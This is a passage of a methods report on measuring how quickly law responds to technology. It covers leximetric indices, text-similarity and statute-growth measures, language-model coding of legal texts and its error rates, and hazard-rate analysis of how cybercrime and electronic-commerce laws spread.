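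Adams and colleagues recommend equal weights unless a researcher has a good reason to depart from them, because each indicator captures a distinct rule. They reject adjusting weights to each country, for example by counting employee representation more heavily in Germany, because the adjustments would be guesswork. They publish every indicator's score unweighted, so that users can choose their own weights. They also compared an average of all 40 indicators with an average of the five groups, and found a correlation of 0.998. This is limited evidence that weighting matters little, because the groups are similar in size (seven to nine indicators each) and the two methods therefore use almost the same weights. The groups correlate only weakly with one another (0.14 to 0.35), so a researcher who cared mainly about dismissal law would probably rank countries differently.

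### What the Cambridge datasets contain

The labour data contain more than 200,000 scores for 117 countries, which produce about 95% of the world's output. Formerly communist countries are covered from the time they abandoned central planning. Deakin and colleagues list 30 countries for the creditor data, but the codebook covers 31, with ten indicators and 7,440 scores. The shareholder and creditor data stop in 2013, so they cannot show how company or insolvency law has responded to any technology since then. The team is working on an extension of both.

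In the creditor index, a score of 0 means that a law exists and gives no protection. The coders leave the score blank if there was no law on the subject or if they could not find the data. This suits economists better than researchers studying how fast law adapts, because the years without a law may be the lag those researchers want to measure, and they would need to separate them from the years with missing information.

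The labour scores show worker protection rising slowly across the world since 1970. Billa and colleagues find steep falls in only four countries: Britain in the 1980s, New Zealand about ten years later, Georgia in the mid-2000s, and Ukraine from 2022. Siems (2007), in *Shareholder Protection around the World ("Leximetric II")*, found that shareholder protection also improved in most of the 20 countries he studied between 1995 and 2005, and that their laws became more alike.

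The team has made only small modifications to its algorithms since first publishing them in 2007. Consistency over time requires this, but it means that the index can register only changes in the subjects on its list. Carter, Deakin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the legal and economic implications of the Employment Rights Act 2025*, used the index to score the British Act, which became law in December 2025. The Act regulates zero-hours contracts, under which an employer guarantees no hours of work. The existing 40 indicators did not deal with these contracts directly, so the researchers wrote new ones for them, and for some kinds of leave and trade union rights. The separate Platform Work Index fills a similar gap. Without these additions, the data would have shown legal responses to zero-hours contracts and platform work only where the general indicators happened to pick them up.

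Carter and colleagues also departed from the dating rule, under which a law counts only once it is in force. They scored the Act as it would stand once the government had implemented it, and concluded that British law would move closer to the OECD average but remain less protective overall. That is reasonable for a forecast, but such scores do not belong in the historical series.

### Spamann's recoding of the shareholder scores

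The best-known test of a leximetric index examined the shareholder scores that La Porta and colleagues published in 1998. Their index gave a country one point for each of six protections that its law contained. By the time Spamann published *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* in 2010, more than a hundred articles had used the index to measure shareholder protection.

La Porta's team had worked mainly from secondary sources, such as Price Waterhouse guides to doing business abroad, and had not involved lawyers in collecting the data. Spamann kept the original definitions and recoded 46 of the 49 countries, leaving out three where he could not find a suitable lawyer. As Spamann (2008) explains in *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, he sent a questionnaire to lawyers in each country, asked follow-up questions, and checked their answers against primary legal materials. He wrote a 15-page coding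 protocol and documented the law in a 197-page appendix. Where a definition was ambiguous, he coded every plausible reading. For his main results he used the reading he found most sensible, which also produced the scores closest to the originals.

Even so, he corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries, and the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53. The corrections affected 25 of the 30 civil law countries and 8 of the 16 common law countries. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

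Many of the errors were inconsistencies. Austria and Germany have almost identical provisions that give existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, but the original index gave Austria the point and Germany nothing. Cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder cast all their votes for one board candidate, is optional but not the default in both Finland and the United States, yet the United States scored 1 and Finland 0. In each case, either score would have been defensible if both countries had received it. Other scores were wrong under any reasonable reading of the definition. By Spamann's count, 44 of the 46 countries gave small shareholders a right to challenge major decisions or to have the company buy them out, but only 24 had received the point.

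With the corrected scores, the gap between common law and civil law countries was no longer statistically significant. Shareholder protection was no longer associated with dispersed ownership or larger stock markets, and a well-known finding that weak protection had deepened the Asian financial crisis of 1997 no longer held. The association between shareholder protection and the efficient allocation of capital remained.

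La Porta and several colleagues published a revised index in 2008 that incorporated most of Spamann's corrections but changed some of the definitions. Common law countries again scored higher on average. One component covers whether companies may require shareholders to deposit or freeze their shares before a meeting in order to vote. In the revised index, a country loses the point only if its law expressly permits this requirement, and keeps the point if the law permits it by leaving companies free to write their own rules. Spamann objects that this scores the wording of a law instead of its effect, and he seems to be right about that component. But he acknowledges that newer measures, such as an index of rules against self-dealing by company insiders, predict the size of stock markets. Which index to trust therefore depends partly on what counts as shareholder protection, which more careful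 coding cannot settle.

An index has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. Spamann gives an example from Hong Kong and Nigeria. Hong Kong requires a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares, except when it offers them to existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Nigeria requires a vote every time. The original index gave Hong Kong the point for protecting existing shareholders and Nigeria nothing, although Nigerian shareholders had at least as much control. These scores were wrong even though anyone could have reproduced them by repeating the coding.

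Adams and colleagues code a rule by its effect, whatever its legal label. For example, some countries have a "probation period" before protection against dismissal begins, and others have a "qualifying period". The team scores both under one indicator because both delay the protection.

### Central coding or local experts

Spamann relied on local lawyers for information but argues against letting them score their own countries. Having them do so could avoid misreadings of foreign law, but a lawyer may misunderstand the question, and each will fill gaps in a definition differently. For example, one will count only mandatory rules, while another will also count optional ones.

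Spamann cites a survey by Pagano and Volpin, who wanted to extend La Porta's scores to later years. They showed each local expert the existing score for their country and asked whether the answer had changed. The experts noticed eight mistakes, far fewer than Spamann later found. He suspects that they read the definitions in whatever way made the existing score correct. Norway and the United States both had cumulative voting only as an option, but the original index scored Norway 0 and the United States 1. Neither country's expert objected, and neither could have spotted the inconsistency without seeing the other's score.

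The Cambridge labour team followed Spamann's advice by consulting national experts about what the law was but assigning all the scores itself. It did so partly because recruiting an expert coder for each of more than a hundred countries would have been too expensive. For the Cambridge creditor index, by contrast, Armour and colleagues list different coders for different countries, and the instructions tell the coders to rely on their knowledge of their own country's law and to add intermediate scores where they think necessary. Adams and colleagues accept that this approach may work when there are relatively few countries, but Spamann's objection applies to 31 countries as much as to 117.

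One weakness of central coding is that a small group can share the same mistakes. Five people currently code the labour index and settle the final scores by discussion. Billa and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. To address it, the team published a draft of the latest scores in June 2023 and asked labour lawyers around the world for comments. It also gives a legal source and explanation for every score, which automated coding does not always allow. The team expects that a national expert who applied the algorithm would arrive at the same score, or at least see how the team had reached a different one. The first part of that claim is harder to believe, because the Uber example shows how much room for judgment the graduated scales leave. The strongest test would be for a second team to code the same laws without seeing the first team's scores, and then compare the results.

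### Law on the books and law in action

The Cambridge scores describe the law as written. Other indices rely at least partly on surveys, which can capture how the law works in practice. The World Bank based the employment scores in its Doing Business project largely on survey responses from law firms and other businesses, and the OECD has used responses from government officials.

Adams and colleagues give several reasons for using texts anyway. Nobody today could meaningfully estimate how strong a country's dismissal law felt in 1975. The law firms and officials who answer surveys are also a narrow group, and outsiders can't check their answers unless the index makers publish them. Their most important reason is that a score combining a rule with its enforcement is impossible to interpret, because a low number could mean either a weak rule or a strong rule that nobody enforces.

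Spamann's work supports this last point. Freezing shares before a meeting used to be common among companies in Germany but not in the United States, although it was legal in both countries. The original index gave the United States a point for this item and Germany none. Whatever the reason for those scores, a dataset that coded practice as law could not be used to test whether the law influences companies, because its measure of law would already include companies' habits.

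The drawback is that a well-drafted statute receives a high score even if it is widely ignored. People at conferences have told the Cambridge team that a country's score does not match their impression of its law in practice. The team changes a score if it has misread the law or misapplied the algorithm, but refuses to adjust scores to match impressions, since this would introduce new inconsistencies. It suggests combining the index with separate data, such as the World Bank's Rule of Law index or Freedom House's ratings of political and legal rights.

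Using a national rule-of-law rating solves only part of the problem, because the rating is the same for every statute, whereas a government may inspect factories diligently and never check how firms use software. The specialised authority for a new technology may not exist yet, as in the EU member states that missed the AI Act's deadline for designating one. Billa and colleagues mention better sources, such as the International Labour Organization's data on workplace inspections and national counts of employment disputes, and think a systematic index of enforcement may be possible in future.

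### What an index contributes to measuring speed

An index shows the year in which a law changed, but not what prompted the change. The Cambridge team built the labour index to estimate how law affects employment, productivity and inequality, whereas a study of how fast law adapts has to treat legal change as the effect of new technology.

Sometimes the cause of a change is easy to find outside the index. Few people would doubt that the pandemic explains most of the sudden changes in dismissal law in 2020. But somebody looking for adaptation could misread the rise in British scores for working time and flexible employment in the 1990s and 2000s. Billa and colleagues attribute it largely to EU directives that Britain had to implement, not to the growth of part-time and temporary work. The directives may themselves have been a response to changes in work, but in that case the lag to measure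 is how long the EU took to respond.

Deakin and Pourkermani (2026), in *The Effects of Labour Laws on Productivity, Employment, Unemployment*, describe labour laws as responses to crises that industrial capitalism generates, with the nineteenth-century British Factory Acts as their example. They also point out that protection can decay when technology and working arrangements change and people begin to doubt whom the rules cover. A score that stays flat for twenty years may therefore mean that the law was adequate throughout, or that it became obsolete in Salvador's sense while its text stayed the same.

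Legal history can sometimes supply the context that index scores leave out. Germany first legislated in 1884 on company charters that required shareholders to deposit their shares before a meeting. Spamann found an 1861 commentary that already described such charters, and commentaries from the 1880s that explained the new statute as a response to them and to abuses. The law therefore lagged the practice by at least 23 years, and the trigger is documented. An index would have recorded at most the 1884 date. Under the definition in La Porta's revised index, the provision would also have counted as evidence of weaker shareholder protection because it expressly mentioned the practice, even though it was intended to restrict it.

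Researchers can also pair an index with a yearly series for whatever the law might be responding to. Billa and colleagues cite a study of India by Deakin and Sarkar, which compared labour law scores with economic data and concluded that the law had mostly responded to economic fluctuations and had done less to shape them. Governments publish unemployment figures every year, so the second series already existed. For a new technology, researchers would have to build one, for example by estimating how many employers used monitoring software in each country and year. In the invented example, suppose the software reached A's employers in 2012 and B's in 2021. A's index changed first, but its law took ten years to respond, compared with two for B's.

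## Measuring law by its text: length, links, similarity and machine coding

A leximetric score depends on someone reading a rule and deciding whether it deserves 0.5 or 0.75. A computer can measure some features of a law without that judgment, by counting words and cross-references or calculating how much of one law's wording also appears in another. Anyone who applies the same procedure to the same texts will get the same figures. Language models now also do some of the lawyer's work of finding provisions and proposing scores, and researchers have begun to measure how often they make mistakes.

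### The length of a statute

Cooter and Ginsburg used word counts as a rough measure of how specific a law is, though they acknowledge exceptions, such as a speed limit, which is short but completely specific. Languages also differ in how many words they need, so they adjusted their counts by comparing versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The English version has 1,741 words and the Finnish 1,272, so they multiplied Finnish counts by 1.37. They reduced Dutch counts by 11%.

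After this correction, the Dutch law on electronic commerce had 17,735 words and the Swedish one 1,669. Countries with long laws on one subject tended to have long laws on others. The correlation between the lengths of works council and immigration laws, for example, was 0.74. Electronic commerce fitted this pattern worst, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.23, although its data were incomplete. Britain had the longest law on each of the other three subjects but ranked fifth on electronic commerce among the ten countries with a figure.

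None of this shows how quickly anyone acted. A government can write 17,000 words in a year or 1,700 in ten.

Italy's record shows why length is a poor guide to speed. Deadlock in parliament had left the country far behind in implementing directives, so in 1989 it set up a procedure for dealing with the previous year's directives in a single statute. In the first five years it implemented 600 directives, as many as in the previous thirty years. The change in procedure raised the yearly rate sixfold, which a word count would not have shown.

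### Growth in volume and cross-references

Researchers can measure change over time by comparing a country's whole body of law from one year to the next. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) does this for all federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. It treats each year's statutes as a network in which each section links to the sections it cites.

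American federal statutes grew 51%, from 14.0 to 21.2 million words, and German ones grew 64%, from 4.5 to 7.4 million, or about 1.7% and 2.1% a year. Cross-references grew 53% in the United States and 81% in Germany, so a reader of German law has to look up other sections more often than before.

To find out which subjects were growing, Katz and colleagues grouped chapters that cite one another heavily, because the official headings are too broad. A single title of the United States Code covers social security, energy policy and space. Their grouping algorithm follows references at random, roughly as a lawyer moves between sections. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both the United States and Germany. German law on renewable energy and the power grid also grew quickly, and it is the closest of these subjects to a response to new technology.

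A series like this could show when the law on a subject starts to expand. A researcher could then compare it with a yearly series for the technology, such as the amount of wind power installed. Katz and colleagues suggest combining legal networks with data on patents and research spending.

But net growth leaves out much of what legislators do. If a parliament repeals 10,000 words about telegraphs and enacts 10,000 about mobile phones, the total stays the same. In 2006, a busy year for the legislature, Germany passed eight statutes to clear out old law, and every measure of the size of its federal law fell.

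*Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) covers regulations written by government agencies as well as statutes, for the years 1998 to 2019. American federal regulations grew from 43.9 to 84.3 million words, and the number of cross-references among them rose by 159%. Regulations accounted for about seven-eighths of the new American text, so a study of statutes alone would have missed most of it. In Germany, by contrast, statutes grew faster than regulations. The American figures are compatible with the claim by Marchant and colleagues that agencies have become slower, because an agency can issue more text even while taking longer over each rule.

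The United States Code can lag several years behind the actual law because its editors need time to incorporate new statutes. Dating American laws by when they appeared in the Code would therefore measure the editors' delay as well as that of Congress. The German database that both studies used stores a new version of a law for each day on which changes take effect, so comparing the two collections without correcting for the editors' delay would make the United States look slower than it was.

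### Similarity between laws

Similarity measures compare the wording of two laws and produce a distance between 0, for identical texts, and 1, for texts with nothing in common. Two of the most common are Jaccard distance and cosine distance.

Jaccard distance considers only which words appear. If *X* and *Y* are the sets of words in the two texts, it is

1 − (number of words in both) ÷ (number of words in either)

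Cosine distance also takes account of how often each word appears. It treats each text as a list of word counts, *A* and *B*, and measures the angle between them:

1 − (*A* · *B*) ÷ (|*A*| |*B*|)

*A* · *B* multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and |*A*| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *A*.

Take three invented clauses:

- Clause 1: "A company must delete the data on request."
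- Clause 2: "A company need not delete the data on request."
- Clause 3: "Firms shall erase personal information whenever people ask."

Clause 1 has eight words and clause 2 has nine, and they share seven. Together they use ten different words, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Neither clause repeats a word, so the cosine distance is 1 − 7/√(8 × 9), or about 0.18. Clauses 1 and 3 share no words, so both distances are 1, even though these clauses impose nearly the same duty and clause 2 removes it. These measures can detect copied wording, but they cannot show that two laws require the same thing.

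McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, used both distances to ask whether countries are converging on European data protection rules. As benchmarks, they first measured pairs of laws whose relationship was already known. India's Companies Act of 1956 drew heavily on the British Act of 1948, and the two have a cosine distance of 0.147 and a Jaccard distance of 0.541. For an American tax provision and an unrelated part of the German fiscal code, the distances are 0.795 and 0.926.

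Among these benchmarks, McNicholas and Crum list a 1988 Italian rule of criminal procedure as a known case of influence from the American rules of evidence. Its Jaccard distance from them is 0.921, almost the same as for the unrelated tax laws. The method can therefore miss borrowing when a legislature writes a borrowed idea in its own words.

They then compared data protection laws with 20 gaming compacts, which are agreements on gambling between American states and Native American tribes, and with ten bills of rights from countries with a shared legal origin. They counted a pair as similar if its cosine distance was below 0.2 or its Jaccard distance below 0.69.

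| | Data protection laws | Gaming compacts | Bills of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance | 0.386 | 0.422 | 0.604 |
| Average Jaccard distance | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| Similar pairs, by cosine | 1.39% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Similar pairs, by Jaccard | 14.06% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Years between the four most similar pairs, by cosine | 3.5 | 8.75 | 28 |
| Years between the four most similar pairs, by Jaccard | 3.5 | 8.5 | 38.5 |

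Data protection laws are the most similar to one another on average, but whether they contain the most near-copies depends on which of the two measures is used. On the cosine measure, gaming compacts have over five times the share of similar pairs that data protection laws have.

McNicholas and Crum conclude that imitation, more than learning, drives many new adoptions. They define learning as taking account of how a law worked elsewhere, including its costs and its effect on privacy, and imitation as copying without waiting to find out. Their main evidence is that the most similar laws are only 3.5 years apart, which gave the later legislature little time to observe results. They also found that data protection law spread with few pauses, with periods of stasis taking up 13.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for gaming compacts.

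The evidence that countries copy one another is fairly good. For example, the laws of Barbados and of Antigua and Barbuda share six legal grounds for processing personal data, and Barbados adds a seventh. The evidence against learning is weaker because it rests on only four pairs of laws. The comparison sets may also be unfair, since countries wrote bills of rights over a much longer period. If countries had passed their data protection laws evenly over 15 years, two laws picked at random would be five years apart on average, so a gap of 3.5 years would not be remarkable. Two neighbours may also have copied the same European text after each had spent years watching how it worked.

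Text similarity can help measure only relative speed, because the time between two laws doesn't show how long either country took to respond to the technology. Copying can therefore make a late response look fast. According to CNIL's *The European model*, an article from the French data protection authority, the Republic of Congo's 2019 law draws on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and on its 2002 directive on electronic privacy. The law came only a year after the GDPR began to apply, but 24 years after the EU's first data protection directive, and computers had been storing personal records for even longer. Because the law combines two models, it may also score as only moderately similar to each.

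### Finding and coding provisions with language models

About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months compiling tables of how the states' unemployment insurance laws differ. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) used these tables to test language models. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks out passages that look relevant and the model answers from them.

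The best of five models, all released in 2024, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Some mistakes were elementary. For example, Colorado and federal law both count a person as an employer if they employ somebody on 20 days, each in a different week, but the model gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for federal law.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested a purpose-built tool called STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from the same source. STARA splits a legal code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each depends on, and uses a language model to identify the relevant provisions. It answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for Westlaw AI and 64% for Lexis+ AI, both commercial products. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

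Afane and colleagues found that many of STARA's apparent errors were omissions by the government's lawyers. The department had listed ten states with schemes that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits. STARA found nine of them and five more that the lawyers had missed. Once the researchers corrected the answer key, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. That figure may be slightly too high, because they rechecked answers where STARA and the lawyers disagreed, so an error that both had made would still count as correct.

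In a study of speed, the kind of error a tool makes matters as much as its error rate. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules listed in the answer key, so relying on it would make many states appear not to have responded yet. Westlaw AI found 91% but also reported 596 rules that were not in the key, which would credit states with laws they might never have passed.

For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), five researchers collected and coded rules on general-purpose AI in about seven weeks. Their codebook, which defines the categories and the values a coder may enter, went through fourteen major versions as difficult cases came up. Versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model located candidate provisions in the official texts and proposed a value for each field. A researcher then checked each provision against its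 source and confirmed or corrected every field. Of the 587 records, the team extracted 116 by hand, 373 with a model's help, and 98 with a model's help from translated text.

Every model-assisted record has a confidence flag, and a second researcher had to check any record flagged as low-confidence. The team lacked fluent readers of Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, so it used Claude Opus and Mistral to translate texts in those languages and then translate them back. People reviewed the passages where the versions differed in substance. Outside experts also checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

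These precautions are sensible, but if a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, the rules required only one researcher to check the record, and that researcher had already seen the model's answer. The record counts also don't show how often researchers changed what the model proposed. A better test would be to have some researchers code a sample without seeing the model's values.

The dataset's most useful feature for measuring speed may be how it treats missing rules. Schwab and colleagues record a "confirmed absence" only after completing a fixed search, and otherwise mark the coverage as uncertain. This separates jurisdictions that had no rule from those that nobody had searched properly. Blanks in the Cambridge creditor index do not separate the two. But the dataset describes the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026, so it will show change only if somebody collects the data again.

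Missing documents can cause errors in machine coding however well a model reads. Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026), in *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, built a question-answering system on 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions. Of these, 95 came from four North American jurisdictions and 13 from eleven African ones. When asked to compare the national AI strategies of Egypt and India, the system found only brief mentions of India's and replied that it could not fully compare them. A program limited to yes-or-no answers might well have recorded that India had no strategy.

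### How far models and people agree

Researchers usually report agreement between coders as a kappa score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Models tend to agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models labelled passages of company privacy policies with a kappa of 0.858. With the same instructions, on 3,726 passages that people had already labelled, the kappa against the human majority was 0.629. The people's agreement with one another averaged 0.71 across categories. According to the paper, agreement among models reflects clear instructions and an easy task, and is no substitute for agreement among experts.

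*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a test closer to legal coding, in which three separate runs of a language model coded the legal powers of oversight bodies in six countries. The runs agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.82 but matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53% of cases. They were within one step in 94% of cases, and where they differed, it was often because the model chose "partial" and the researchers "yes". A one-step difference may be tolerable in a strictness score but may not be in a date, because whether a weak early law counts as "yes" or "partial" can shift the recorded date of a country's first response by years.

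Agreement also depends on the question. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026), models and people agreed most on clearly defined items, such as tax relief for firms that invest in research, and least on broad or overlapping categories.

High raw agreement can be misleading when the feature being coded is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test in which new human coders repeated the text coding from several earlier studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders gave the same answer more than 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was poor, below 0.45 on a scale similar to kappa. These coders had no training, so a professional team would probably do better. The early years of any new area of law have the same imbalance. If only 5% of jurisdictions have a law, a model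 that always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time but will never find a first response.

Small error rates also add up when a researcher uses a model to date a law. Suppose a country passes its first law in the tenth year of the data, and the model reads the country's statutes separately for each year and is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all nine earlier years right is 0.95⁹, or 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that it dates the law too early. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, since statutes change little from year to year. A model that misreads an old provision may misread it every time, and so date the law to the first year of the data.

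Having the model read only the text that has changed would be safer. Katz and colleagues matched 94% to 100% of the passages in each year's statutes to passages in the next year's, and most of the unmatched passages reflected real changes. A model could sort the new passages by subject, and a lawyer could then check the relevant ones and take the date from the official record.

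## How fast laws spread: adoption curves, hazard rates and the case of internet law

Once researchers know when many countries adopted a kind of law, they can measure how fast it spread. They usually show this with an adoption curve, which plots the share of jurisdictions that have the law over time. Internet law suits this method because hardly any country had it in 1990 and international organisations have counted the adopters for years.

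The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, keeps one such count. Its Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that opened for signature in 2001, is also open to countries outside Europe. Members agree to outlaw certain acts committed against or using computers, and to give investigators powers to secure electronic evidence. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) counts the UN member states that have such offences "largely in place", meaning that they have adopted specific provisions matching most of the treaty's articles on offences. The number rose from 70 of 193 states in January 2013 to 134 in December 2025.

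### From a curve to a rate

The number of new adopters per year can misrepresent how fast a law spreads, because it must eventually fall as fewer countries are left without the law. If 190 of the 193 UN member states already have it, at most three can adopt it the next year.

The hazard rate avoids this problem. It is the yearly rate at which jurisdictions still without a law adopt one. The name comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death. If the rate *h* stays constant for *t* years, the number of states without the law shrinks from N₀ to N₁, and

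h = ln(N₀ ÷ N₁) ÷ t

The number of states without the offences largely in place fell from 123 in January 2013 to 100 five years later. The hazard rate for that period is ln(1.23) ÷ 5, or about 4.1% a year.

| Survey | States with offences largely in place | States without | New adopters a year since last survey | Hazard rate since last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 70 (36%) | 123 | | |
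| January 2018 | 93 (48%) | 100 | 4.6 | 4.1% |
| February 2020 | 106 (55%) | 87 | 6.2 | 6.7% |
| December 2025 | 134 (69%) | 59 | 4.8 | 6.6% |

The number of new adopters of cybercrime law each year rose after 2018, then fell back almost to its old level. The hazard rate also rose but stayed above its earlier level, because the 4.8 adopters a year after 2020 came from a smaller pool of remaining non-adopters. The Council of Europe's conclusion that the pace of reform has "significantly increased since 2018" fits the hazard rate better than the raw count.

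The evidence that adoption sped up is only moderately strong. Twenty-three states adopted in the first five years and 41 in the next eight. If adoptions were independent chance events and the underlying pace had not changed, a difference this large would still occur about one time in seventeen.

### Countries that have not adopted yet

The 59 states without the offences in December 2025 are censored cases because their lags had not ended by then. The same is true of the six American states that had no workmen's compensation law in January 1922.

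Leaving out countries that have not yet passed a law makes the average lag look too short. In an invented example, three of five countries have passed a law ten years after a technology arrives, with lags of 2, 4 and 6 years. The average of these lags is 4 years. But the other two countries have already waited 10 years each, so the average for all five must be at least (2 + 4 + 6 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 = 6.4 years.

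The median lag is a better measure when some countries have not yet adopted a law. It is 6 years here, the lag of the third country out of five, no matter when or whether the last two adopt. The hazard rate also accounts for those two countries, because it divides the number of adoptions by the total years that all the countries spent waiting. That gives 3 ÷ 32, or about 9.4% a year, and they contribute 20 of the 32 years.

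The median state, the 97th of 193, reached the Council's standard on cybercrime between January 2018 and February 2020, 16 to 18 years after the treaty opened for signature. This figure measures how long a legal template took to reach half the world's states. The lag behind the technology was longer, because the treaty was itself a response to computer crime.

Censoring also affects the start of the series, because seventy states already had the offences in January 2013 and the counts do not show when they adopted them. The counts also do not distinguish a state that legislated in March 2020 from one that legislated in November 2025, because both first appear in the last survey. A dataset that records the year of each law would avoid these problems.

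### Comparing regions

| Region | States | January 2013 | January 2018 | February 2020 | December 2025 | Hazard rate, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 34 (63%) | 6.7% |
| Americas | 35 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 24 (69%) | 6.3% |
| Asia | 42 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 21 (50%) | 2.5% |
| Europe | 48 | 38 | 44 | 44 | 46 (96%) | 12.4% |
| Oceania | 14 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 (64%) | 6.1% |

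In 2013 Africa had the lowest adoption share of any region, at 11%. It has since overtaken Asia, with African countries adopting more than twice as fast as Asian ones. Africa's share is still below the world's 69%, so a ranking by share would make its countries look slow, even though its hazard rate is above the world's rate of 5.7% over the whole period.

Europe's high rate is based on only ten states, eight of which adopted. European states outside this group had adopted before the series begins, and how quickly they did so is unknown.

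The faster pace after 2018 came from Africa and the Americas. Eight African states reached the standard in the five years to January 2018, and another eight in the next two years. The African hazard rate rose from 3.6% to 10.7%, and has averaged about 8% since. The rate in the Americas followed a similar path. In Asia it stayed between 2% and 3% throughout, so whatever sped up adoption elsewhere had little effect there.

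### What counts as having a cybercrime law

All these figures depend on a definition based on how closely a country's laws resemble one treaty. A country whose courts convict hackers under old laws on fraud or criminal damage may be reasonably well covered and still count as having nothing in place. The Council of Europe also has an interest in the treaty's success.

A different threshold would give a very different curve. By December 2025, 94% of states had the offences at least partially in place, and 97% had carried out or begun reforms. In January 2013, 74% had already carried out or begun reforms, but only 36% had the offences largely in place. Some of these reforms will never become law, since the Council reports that drafts sometimes stay pending for years or lapse. It also reports that some governments wait until their police and courts have the capacity to apply a new law, which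 would be one of the better reasons for a long lag.

The Council also counts states with specific powers to secure electronic evidence, such as orders to preserve data. The total rose from 50 in 2013 to 74, then 82, then 104. But the number fell from 13 to 11 in Asia between 2018 and 2020, and from 39 to 37 in Europe between 2020 and 2025. Some states may have repealed their powers, but it seems more likely that the Council revised its assessments in most cases, because it says such powers are sometimes hard to identify without a detailed assessment, and some countries put them in secondary regulations.

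Falls like these make the hazard calculation inaccurate, because it assumes that a jurisdiction with a law keeps it. Between 2018 and 2020 the total rose by eight, but Asia's count fell by two, so at least ten states must have gained the powers. Counting eight gives a rate of 3.3% a year, and counting ten gives 4.2%. The true rate could be higher, because gains and losses may have cancelled out within regions.

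UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported in *Data and privacy unprotected in one third of countries, despite progress* (2020) that 79% of countries had cybercrime legislation in February 2020. In the same month, the Council of Europe found the offences largely in place in 55% of states and at least partially in place in 88%. UNCTAD's figure lies between the two, as one would expect if UNCTAD counted some of the partial laws.

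That explanation fits the figures for Africa, where UNCTAD found laws in 72% of countries and the Council found them largely in place in 41% and at least partially in place in 76%. It doesn't explain why UNCTAD found laws in only 89% of European countries, while the Council found them largely in place in 92% and at least partially in place in all 48. A looser definition cannot produce a lower number, so the two organisations must differ about which countries are European or about which laws they know of. UNCTAD's *Global Cyberlaw Tracker* relies on information from governments, other organisations and individual experts, and marks a country "no data" where it has none. If UNCTAD counts these countries as having no law, its percentages will be too low.

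### Electronic commerce and the model laws

Laws that let people make contracts and sign documents electronically spread earlier, largely from a shared text. In 1996, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, published the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a draft that legislatures can copy or adapt. Under the model law, an electronic method satisfies a legal requirement for a signature if it identifies the person, shows that they approve of the content, and is as reliable as the purpose requires. A second model law, on electronic signatures, followed in 2001.

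UNCITRAL lists 88 states with laws based on its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, or 171 jurisdictions if American states, Canadian provinces, overseas territories and similar units count separately. For its 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures, it lists 40 states and 42 jurisdictions. Two problems complicate using these lists to measure how fast the laws spread, although nearly every entry has a year.

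A newer law can replace an older one in the list. UNCITRAL's *Possible future work on electronic commerce* (2007) recorded Singapore's 1998 act, the earliest act for which it gave a date. Today's list gives 2010 for Singapore, with a note that this law amends earlier legislation.

| Jurisdiction | Year recorded in 2007 | Year in the current list |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1998 | 2010 |
| Australia | 1999 | 2011 |
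| Jordan | 2001 | 2015 |
| Thailand | 2001 | 2019 |
| Sri Lanka | 2006 | 2017 |
| Illinois | 1998 | 2021 |

Counted from 1996, the five countries' average lag is 5 years with the older dates and 18.4 years with the newer ones. Worse, the error makes countries that kept their law up to date look slower, while a country that passed a law in 2000 and never changed it keeps its early date.

The second trap is late reporting. UNCITRAL's *Status of conventions and model laws* (2001) listed eight countries with national laws based on the 1996 text as of June 2001. Later records show that at least 13 had passed one by the end of 2000, including Brunei, India, Mauritius, Mexico and Vanuatu, which were missing from the 2001 list. UNCITRAL updates its list when it hears of a new law, so the counts for the most recent years are always likely to be too low. The current list shows one new state in each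 of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The spread may have slowed, since many countries already have such laws, but the list would show a slowdown even if it had not. When UNCITRAL (2025) surveyed governments, the 23 that replied generally thought they had adopted its texts more fully than its website showed.

US states adopted electronic transactions law much faster than countries have adopted cybercrime law. In 1999 the body that drafts model statutes for the states issued the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which drew on the UN text. Two states passed it that year, 22 in 2000 and 14 in 2001. The number of states without the act therefore fell from 48 at the end of 1999 to 12 at the end of 2001, a hazard rate of about 69% a year, compared with 4% to 7% for cybercrime law worldwide.

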